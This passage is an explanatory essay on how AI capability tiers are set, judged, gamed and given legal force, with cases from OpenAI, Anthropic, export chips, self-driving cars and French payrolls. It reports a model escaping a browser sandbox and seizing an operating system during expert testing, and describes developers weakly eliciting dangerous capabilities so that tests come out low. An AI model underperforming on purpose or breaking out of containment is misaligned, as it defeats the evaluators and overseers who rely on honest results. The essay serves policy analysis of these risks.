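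OpenAI next looked for tests hard enough to be informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

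OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published expert tests describe one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI seems to have inferred that Astra could do the same to many other systems. The inference is plausible, and it led to stricter treatment. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued from the same tests that two systems are not "many".

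Two days later OpenAI released the model, having judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Classifiers and other monitoring were meant to catch what Astra did not refuse, and only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced cyber abilities. Being placed in the highest class had delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks. But the class alone did not establish whether the safeguards were sufficient, so OpenAI's leaders had to judge that themselves.

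### The two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now routinely treats models as reaching its lower biology threshold. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that the model could help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons. It put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same class in that model's September 2026 system card.

The higher threshold, CB-2, is now the harder one to judge. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The current definition of CB-2 requires more than significant help. The model must be able to replace experts so scarce that only a few hundred may exist, and let a team with millions of dollars develop and use a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19.

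In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

These decisions seem to place the burden of proof differently from the decision about Claude Opus 4. In 2025, uncertainty was enough to move a model up. Anthropic was much less certain about Mythos 5 than it had been before, but left the model in the lower class. Its 2024 policy required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, whereas Anthropic now promises to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed one. Even with the same evidence and threshold, a company could reach a different answer depending on whether it must rule danger out or find it.

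This difference matters less in practice than it seems to. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of requests, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry, probably including security strong enough to stop very capable thieves. But it won't commit to meeting that standard alone, because it fears that less careful competitors would then determine the pace of AI development. Google DeepMind attaches a similar condition to the security it recommends for fully automated AI research.

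### A trial with 153 novices

All of these biology decisions relied heavily on what models know and what people can write with a model's help. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

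The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

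This is some of the best evidence available because it measures practical skill, which a written plan leaves out. A beginner with a good plan can still contaminate a dish of cells. The result suggests that the 2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists, and that high scores on biology tests overstate how much practical help a model gives.

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. Only four or five people in each group finished the core sequence. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. A good chance would have required more than 600 participants. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes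 both some harm to performance and a large benefit.

A result that isn't statistically significant can therefore be consistent with "significant" help in Anthropic's sense. It also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to use ASL-3 in May 2025, before the trial had started. The company had to act on the evidence it had, including its written-plan trial, which had found a large difference. The two trials' results probably differ mostly because planning and laboratory skill are different abilities.

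A larger trial of the same kind could settle much of the argument over the lower threshold, provided that the company first stated what increase would count. The trial would also have to measure more than the average benefit. If a few unusually able people, who would be the ones to worry about, benefited greatly and everyone else learned nothing, the average would barely change.

Timing is a harder problem, because a laboratory trial can't precede every release. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. Researchers could instead use laboratory trials to calibrate cheaper written tests, by measuring how much a model with a given score improves results in the laboratory. They would have to repeat the trials from time to time, because newer models might help in ways that the old scores didn't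 capture.

No similar trial could establish whether a model meets the higher threshold, because nobody should ask volunteers to develop a novel weapon, and a test that depends on a few hundred specialists can't enrol many of them. The best evidence would probably come from teams trying to solve difficult but harmless problems that need the same skills, with and without the model. Experts would still have to judge how closely those problems resembled the dangerous ones, so better trials would reduce but not remove the company's discretion over the higher class.

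### How a company's tiers acquire legal force

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the influence of these company frameworks on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In California and the EU, the law requires or encourages developers to write their own capability tiers and then holds them to what they wrote.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to define tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. A signatory that ignored its own tiers would lose its easiest way of showing that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act.

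Astra shows how the rule requiring a higher tier can matter. OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, has three cyber tiers, and the highest uses almost the same definition as Critical. If a model met that definition, OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier. This requirement is useful because it prevents a company from ceasing to classify models once one reaches the top of its scale. The framework has no defined tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code asks for them. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release.

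California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have a framework explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards. The law requires thresholds, which may have several tiers, but the company decides where to set them. If the company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a court could decide whether the company complied.

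An early dispute showed how hard it can be to determine whether a developer has followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had treated as High for cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required against the model acting contrary to human intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. The legal question became what OpenAI's framework meant rather than whether the model was dangerous.

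### Should the regulated company write the class?

The case for this arrangement is that companies know their models best and can act quickly. They see a model's abilities months before anyone else and employ many of the people who can design a good test. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the EU's first harmonised standard for high-risk AI took almost three and a half years. A threshold fixed by statute could be obsolete before the law took effect, as the compute thresholds have begun to show.

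Legal force also improves on a voluntary promise, because before these laws a company could ignore its own threshold and risk little more than embarrassment. Publication lets employees, journalists and rival companies check a company's behaviour against what it has published, as the Midas Project did.

The objection is that a company can make its duties easier by choosing a high threshold, using a vague word, or leaving out a danger. A precise promise is also easier to break than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards if novices' success rate in a laboratory trial doubles, while another promises them if the increase is "meaningful". If the rate rises 2.1-fold, the first developer clearly has to add the safeguards, while the second can argue that the increase isn't meaningful. The more candid company therefore faces a greater risk of a legal penalty.

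Companies appear to separate their legal promises from their broader safety goals. OpenAI designed its legal framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic handles legal duties in separate documents and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments". Both arrangements may be innocent, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and a company may want a broader policy. But a court may have no power to enforce the more ambitious text.

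Expertise is a better reason to let companies design the tests than to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, as with standards committees. A legislature could set that limit, or at least name the risks that every company must cover, and leave the measurement to people who understand the models. The EU's Code names four such risks, but each signatory still decides where its tiers begin.

### What outside assessors can do

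Outside assessors can reduce the company's control over the evidence. The EU's Code generally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities.

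In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. They work in a secure environment, disclose conflicts of interest and can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. They assess the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These matter greatly once a model has reached a capability class, but the assessments don't directly test whether the company put the model in the right class.

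Anthropic's policy comes closer to addressing that question. Its outside reviewers, who cannot have a financial stake in the company, would see an almost complete version of a risk report and publish their view of its reasoning, including any disagreement about the level of risk. But the review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. Because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which is its most demanding, a model it wrongly placed below the threshold would not require outside review unless the Trust asked for it.

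Google DeepMind's framework allows for outside involvement "where required or appropriate". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new lower thresholds and stronger security, but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

None of the three companies gives an outsider the final decision on a model's tier. A company that places its model in a lower tier needs to persuade only its own leaders, and an assessor who disagrees can publish an objection but can't move the model to a higher tier. In Britain, by contrast, a manufacturer that wants the law to treat its car as self-driving must persuade the government.

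## How firms game tiers, and how to tell gaming from efficiency

A company can reach a lower tier by interpreting the evidence in its own favour if the tier depends on its judgement of its own model, but if the tier depends on a number, the company has to change the number. It can do this honestly by training a weaker model, or it can game the tier, which means changing a product's classification without changing what the rule-makers care about.

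Suppose legislators want to supervise the most capable models and draw the line at 10^26 training operations. One developer moves part of its training to a sister company so that neither company passes the line. It is gaming, because it releases the same model as before. Another developer discovers a better method that reaches the same capability with half the operations, which keeps it below the line. That also fits the definition of gaming, though the developer may never have thought about the law. Unlike moving the training, the better method would be worth using even if the law didn't exist.

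Gaming and efficiency both leave a capable model outside the tier, but they call for different responses. Lowering the threshold can bring in models that fall below it because of better methods, but it does little about a company that can miscount its way under any threshold. That requires closing the loophole the company uses, which does nothing about better methods.

### A developer near the line

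Economists call a threshold at which cost jumps a notch. A small model with invented numbers shows who would stop short of one. Let C be a model's training compute in units of 10^26 operations. The developer gains 300 ln(C) million dollars, compared with what it would earn from a model trained with exactly 10^26, and pays 200C million for the training. Its profit, leaving out the earnings of that baseline model, is

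300 ln(C) − 200C.

A little more compute adds 300/C to the gain and 200 to the cost, so the best C is 300/200 = 1.5. The developer compares this with stopping at the line:

- At C = 1.5, profit is 300 × 0.405 − 300 = −178.
- At C = 1, profit is 0 − 200 = −200.

Stopping at 1 therefore costs the developer about $22 million. It stops there if the duties above the line cost $30 million, but trains the larger model and complies if they cost $10 million.

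Now suppose a developer with a bigger market gains 600 ln(C). Its profit is highest at C = 3, where it makes 600 × 1.099 − 600 = $59 million. Stopping at C = 1 would cost it about $259 million, so few rules would deter it from going higher.

A notch mostly affects developers whose plans were only slightly above the line. Stopping at 10^26 operations costs a developer about $1 million if its best training run would have used 1.1 × 10^26, and about $10 million if it would have used 1.33 × 10^26. If the rule costs $10 million to follow, developers would therefore train a cluster of models at or just below 10^26 operations and hardly any between 1 and 1.33 × 10^26. Economists call this cluster bunching.

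Bunching isn't always gaming, because the developer that stops at 1 instead of 1.5 does produce a weaker model. But if it could train at 1.5 and report 1 for $5 million in legal and reorganisation costs, it would prefer that to either honest choice. So would the developer with the bigger market, whenever compliance cost more than $5 million. Large firms therefore have as much reason as smaller ones to exploit a cheap loophole, even though they have little reason to shrink their models to avoid a rule.

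In this model, a better training method doesn't change how much compute the first developer uses. If a new method makes each operation count double, the developer's gain becomes 300 ln(2C), which is the old gain plus $208 million at every value of C. The best C is still 1.5, so the developer trains a more capable system with the same compute. But this result depends on the logarithm. A developer whose customers want a cheap system of a fixed quality would use less compute, and might drop below the threshold for reasons unrelated to the law.

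### Nvidia's export chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. The company responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It made a similar version of the newer H100, called the H800.

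CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia did this legally and openly. The slower connection also had some effect, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, the rule had limited supercomputers and large deployments but never the performance of individual processors. BIS decided that chips like these could still give "nearly comparable AI model training capability", which it had wanted to prevent.

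In October 2023 BIS replaced the rule's test of connection speed with one of "performance density", the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Officials said the density test would catch the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

Splitting a chip into smaller ones does not avoid the new test either. Suppose a designer replaces a chip that scores 5,000 on 800 square millimetres with two that each score 2,500 on 400. The density is 6.25 in both cases, so the smaller chips still need a licence. Mounting several weak chips on one circuit board does not avoid the requirement either, because BIS adds up their performance. The designer can avoid it only by spreading the performance over more silicon, which makes each unit of performance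 more expensive.

Nvidia then designed a chip for the new limits. Under the 2023 rule, weaker data-centre chips still needed an expedited licence for China if they scored at least 2,400, or if they scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 fell below these limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but within months it agreed to grant such licences. Nvidia had changed its designs when the limits changed, which is a very clear sign that a company is designing for the rule.

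### Uber and Tesla in California

Firms can also leave a product unchanged and dispute how it is classified. On 14 December 2016 Uber launched a self-driving pilot in San Francisco, with an employee in each driver's seat. California requires a permit to test a vehicle that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person (The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber vs. California*). Uber said its cars needed someone at the wheel and so fell outside this definition. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop, and two days after the launch the company refused (Fortune, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016).

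On Uber's reading, hardly any test car would need a permit, because companies put safety drivers in test cars when the software isn't ready. Twenty other manufacturers had already obtained permits, and Uber could have had one within 72 hours, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. The classification did not change the danger to other people on the road. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars and Uber withdrew them. Uber had earlier warned that it might take its cars to other jurisdictions, KQED reported, and it moved them to Arizona. It later abandoned its self-driving programme after a fatal crash there. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company was back in the Bay Area with driverless tests in November 2026.

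Tesla told the California DMV in late 2020 that its "Full Self-Driving" software was a Level 2 system, which needs no test permit because the driver must supervise it. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes letters in which the company listed things the software couldn't handle, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. Tesla wrote that even the finished version "will continue to be" Level 2.

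According to the DMV's notes of a March 2021 call, released with California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), the pilot had 824 cars, 71 of them with drivers who did not work for Tesla. Tesla's staff said the software was "firmly in L2" and would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach a higher level. They also conceded that Elon Musk's tweet about reaching Level 5 by the end of the year did not match engineering reality. The DMV wrote back that Tesla would seek a permit if it developed a Level 3 feature.

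In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (Gonzalez, 2021), the chair of the state senate's transportation committee asked the DMV whether the trials endangered the public. She had seen videos in which drivers seemed to prevent collisions only by acting quickly. The DMV began to reconsider its view the next month, but Tesla kept its classification. In March 2026, according to Electrek (2026), an official at the state's utilities commission confirmed that Tesla's paid rides in San Francisco were a chauffeur service. Tesla therefore does not have to do the safety reporting required of Waymo and Zoox.

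The DMV had more success with Tesla's advertising, though the case changed the product's name and not its autonomy level. In December 2025 the DMV found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled customers, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name, and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

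It is harder to say whether Tesla was gaming the levels than whether Uber was. Tesla's cars did need a driver, and the lower classification has limited what it can do. It can't run cars without drivers in California, and it reported only 562 miles of autonomous testing there between 2016 and 2025, all of them by 2019, according to CBT News. In early 2026 the DMV was proposing to require 50,000 such miles before a company could test without a safety driver (Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). But Tesla's chief executive was promising the public full automation while its staff promised the regulator Level 2, which counts against the company. J3016 assigns levels by what the maker intends, so at least one of those accounts was wrong.

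### French firms with 49 employees

The best statistical evidence of bunching comes from France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Their model resembles the notch above, except that managers differ in ability instead of developers differing in their markets. In their model, a firm stays at 49 employees until its manager is good enough that the profit from growing exceeds the cost of the duties, then jumps to about 59. They estimate that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour. Among firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms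 with 47.

But the tax records show how many employees a firm declares, which may differ from how many it has. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The spike at 49 disappeared, even though the paper used the same definition of size as the tax form. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

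Under-reporting seems to have worked. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain that the legal headcount is complicated and that nobody outside the firm has the information to calculate it. Unions looking for firms without a council have to rely on the declared figure, and firms face no serious penalty for a false one.

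Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much. They noted that investment per worker also rises just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. But a firm that has 55 employees and declares 49 would show the same rise, because its investment would be divided by too few workers. They also saw a fainter drop at 50 in payroll headcounts, so some firms may really have stayed small. Still, the recalculation is better evidence because it changes the data source while keeping the same definition of size. Much of the French bunching was probably misreporting, and the duties may well have cost the economy less than the 3.4% of GDP that Garicano and colleagues estimated.

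### Routes open to AI developers

An AI developer also does its own count of training operations, and the law leaves it some choice about what to include. California's law and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both count operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither mentions operations used to make training data, for example by having one model write text for another to learn from. A recital to the EU's AI Act lists the generation of such synthetic data among the activities that count.

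This can decide a model's tier in the EU. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

That is just below the EU's line. If a larger model that uses 200 billion parameters per token wrote all the training text, at about two operations per parameter for each token, it needed another

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations.

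The total is 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the larger model generated only one trillion of the tokens, that would add 4 × 10^23, and the new model would stay below the threshold.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". This makes it harder to decide which operations to count, because the student also benefits from those used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, adding these to the student's total would make every student a frontier model, even a weak chatbot for a phone. Leaving them out would understate the capability of a student that comes close to its teacher. Neither count tracks capability well, so testing the student would be better. Distillation also has an ordinary business purpose, since small models are cheaper to run.

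In California, a developer that distilled its own frontier model would still be a frontier developer. But if it kept the original model for internal use and released only the distilled models, it might never have to publish a report on the products people use.

A developer could also split the training between two companies. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has exceeded California's threshold by itself. California adds up affiliates' revenue but not their operations, so the rule that exempts a small firm adapting an unrelated company's model could also help two companies with the same owner. A court might disregard the split, especially if the same engineers did both parts of the training.

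Splitting a firm is more obviously useless against a revenue line, where affiliates do count.

Where a tier depends on tests, the easiest way to game it is to put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of its attempts. If testers allow ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. With 100 attempts, it is about 95%. A company that stopped after ten failures could truthfully report that the model had failed, and nobody could prove from the report that it had stopped early on purpose.

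A company that tests its model weakly for dangerous capabilities might just have had a small testing budget. A fair check is to compare these tests with the ones it uses in its advertising. If the model gets tools, long thinking time and many attempts when the company tests how well it writes software, but none of these when the company tests how well it designs pathogens, the company probably wants a low score on pathogen design.

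### Signs of gaming

The chip, car and payroll cases suggest three signs of gaming that a regulator should look for. One is a cluster near the threshold that moves when the threshold moves, as Nvidia's designs did. Another is a company that describes its product differently to customers and to the regulator. A third is a declared number that does not match records kept for another purpose.

Records of the third kind exist for training compute. A developer's cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use each show an upper limit on how much training it could have done. If a developer ran the 16,000 chips from the earlier example for 65 days, enough for 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but reported 9 × 10^24, it would need to explain what the chips did for the other 49 days.

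None of these cases shows that an AI developer has stopped just short of a compute line, and this would be hard to detect from outside because many developers don't publish their training compute and few models are near either line. The EU also allows for 30% error, so models clustered at 9.5 × 10^24 could be reported on either side of 10^25. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26, but this looks more like efficiency than gaming, since the company wants to lower the line to 10^25, and a firm staying below the line to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose that. Developers have more reason to stay below a line when the duties above it are heavier, so the absence of an obvious cluster while the duties are light would be weak evidence of what they would do if an expensive audit began at the line.

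### Remedies and their price

Regulators can weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by keeping the duties at the first tier light. In the notch model, duties costing $1 million would deter only developers who wanted to exceed the threshold by up to about 10%. Unlike most other remedies, this one doesn't make it harder for a company to know which duties apply to it, but light duties may not be enough for the most dangerous models.

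**Affiliate rules** treat companies under common control as one. In 2023, BIS applied a version of this by requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries such as Germany. Exporters therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Chinese companies could still rent the chips from foreign cloud providers, a gap that BIS narrowed only in November 2026.

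The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate shows how easily such rules go wrong. It covers an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. A court might well reject that reading, and Congress could fix the definition by changing a few words. Defining control would be harder. A cloud company that owns a quarter of a laboratory and supplies all its chips might control it in practice without having formal control.

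The bill also **counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it**. Suppose a developer pays $1.2 billion for chips and spreads the cost over four years in its accounts. The accounts would show $900 million in the first three years, below the bill's $1 billion threshold for large developers, but the bill would count the whole payment at once. On the first day of every month, spending is totalled over the previous 36 months, so a company gains little by delaying a purchase until after the financial year ends.

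The developer must still decide how much of the spending is "attributable" to developing AI. If it uses the chips for training 80% of the time and for serving customers the rest, it might count $960 million and stay in the lower tier. At 85%, it would count $1.02 billion and move up. A small change in an internal estimate can determine whether it needs an annual audit. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the threshold could enter the higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly. Excluding safety spending would fix that, but it would give companies a reason to label ordinary work "safety".

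**Using several criteria** helps only if a firm has to stay below all of them. BIS's 2023 rule works this way, since a chip needs a licence if it fails either of two tests. But a developer can escape the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers by staying below either the revenue line or the spending line. Applying those tiers to developers that cross either line would close that route but catch more harmless cases. CSET found that the 2023 chip rule reached high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, not just those that developers need for frontier models. BIS softened this by asking whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres, which spares many gaming chips but may mean that a company needs legal advice on its advertising.

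**Discretionary designation** is the hardest to game, because there is no fixed threshold for a firm to stay just below. The European Commission has this power under Article 51 and could use it to designate a distilled model with unusual abilities, or a model whose training two related companies had split between them. But when a developer commits money to a training run, it can't be sure which duties it will have at the end. Officials could also treat similar firms differently, and a cautious regulator might never use the power.

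Article 51 limits this uncertainty by combining the Commission's power to designate models with a numerical presumption, so most developers can predict their class from a compute estimate. The developers with most reason to worry about designation are those whose models perform far better than expected for their compute, whether through efficient training or through accounting that lowers the reported total. The Commission can designate such a model for its capabilities without determining which explanation is true or proving that the developer meant to avoid the law.

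## Who may change a tier, when and in which direction

The European Commission can add a single model to a tier and can also change the compute threshold itself. American legislators have been less willing to delegate that power. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, on advice from a state department. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. Companies can rewrite the tiers in their own safety policies whenever their leaders agree.

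| Scheme | Who can change the line | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute line | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When needed to reflect the state of the art |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | Up or down | Department's advice due yearly from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | An under secretary of commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years, then 180 days' delay |
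| Company safety policies | The company | Up or down | At any time |

### The Commission's power

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a regulation it writes under a power given to it by the EU's legislature. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the text and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. Either can veto the act within three months, or six if it asks for more time, but neither can rewrite it. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

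The Commission could use this power to raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25 if the present one covered too many mediocre models, or lower it to 3 × 10^24 if dangerous models were falling below it. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It had not changed the threshold by July 2026. It has less need to hurry than an American regulator would, because it can designate an individual model below the threshold in the meantime.

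The Commission can add uses to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, more easily than it can remove them. It can add a use that falls within an area the Act already names and is at least as risky as one already on the list, but covering a danger in a new area requires a new law. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that the removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

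### California's power to recommend

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of its two classes of developer need changing, and if so how. The legislature does not have to act on the report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that July, describes an earlier draft of the bill that let the state's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation every year. But if the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law before covering them. By September legislators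 had replaced the power to redefine the term with yearly advice from the department. The committee listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The law gives the department five factors to consider, which are applied below to Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

1. **Similar thresholds elsewhere.** The department must look at international standards and federal rules, and match a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. The EU's line is at 10^25, but EU law is neither an international standard nor a federal rule, so it carries little formal weight here. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its line at 10^26, that would count against the change.
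2. **Input from stakeholders.** The California Department of Technology said it would review only comments sent through its form before 1 June 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic disclosed the compute behind its models in December. The department can still use both, because the law separately tells it to assess recent evidence, but the people who commented could not have known about either.
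3. **Early warning.** A developer can tell about equally early with either number whether the law will cover it.
4. **Simplicity.** The calculation stays the same, but more companies have to do it, including some that adapt other firms' models. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on training somebody else's model further would become a frontier developer.
5. **Outside verification.** This would get harder. The cluster of 16,000 chips from the earlier examples needs about six months for a run of 10^26 operations, but only 18 days for 10^25. An outsider looking at electricity use or chip purchases is much more likely to notice the longer run.

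The present and proposed numbers do about equally well on early warning and simplicity, and the present one is slightly better for verification. The case for the change therefore has to rest on the purpose of the definitions, which the law also states. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier. A finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) adds that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

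Both numbers fail that test. A line at 10^26 misses most of the 2026 models of a leading developer, while a line at 10^25 would catch dozens of models, some from companies well behind the leaders. The department could solve this by changing the definitions separately, since the law has it consider each one. It could recommend lowering the line for a frontier model to 10^25 but counting a company as a frontier developer only if it has trained at least one model above 10^26. Anthropic would then have to report on its smaller models too, and a start-up with a single model at 2 × 10^25 would have no obligations. The obvious gap is that a laboratory could also avoid any obligations by keeping every model at 9 × 10^25.

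In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If that is right, a threshold set somewhat too low does little harm as long as the duties are light, while one set too high keeps the state from learning about the models it misses.

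### A wider Californian plan, and quarterly limits

In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published a set of recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Department of Technology belongs to this agency, but the recommendations are separate from the department's yearly review. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Governor Newsom brought together the experts behind the recommendations after AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies.

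According to the Governor of California, the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The intended scope is probably narrower than this wording, which would cover even a two-person start-up with a scheduling app, because the spending test that AVERI endorsed would be pointless if every firm had the same duties. The more important change may be that the state would write the standards, whereas SB 53 leaves their content to each company.

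None of this is law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

One of the recommendations, a power to cap recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors), is already the subject of a bill. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power a company could use for such work. It would also make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

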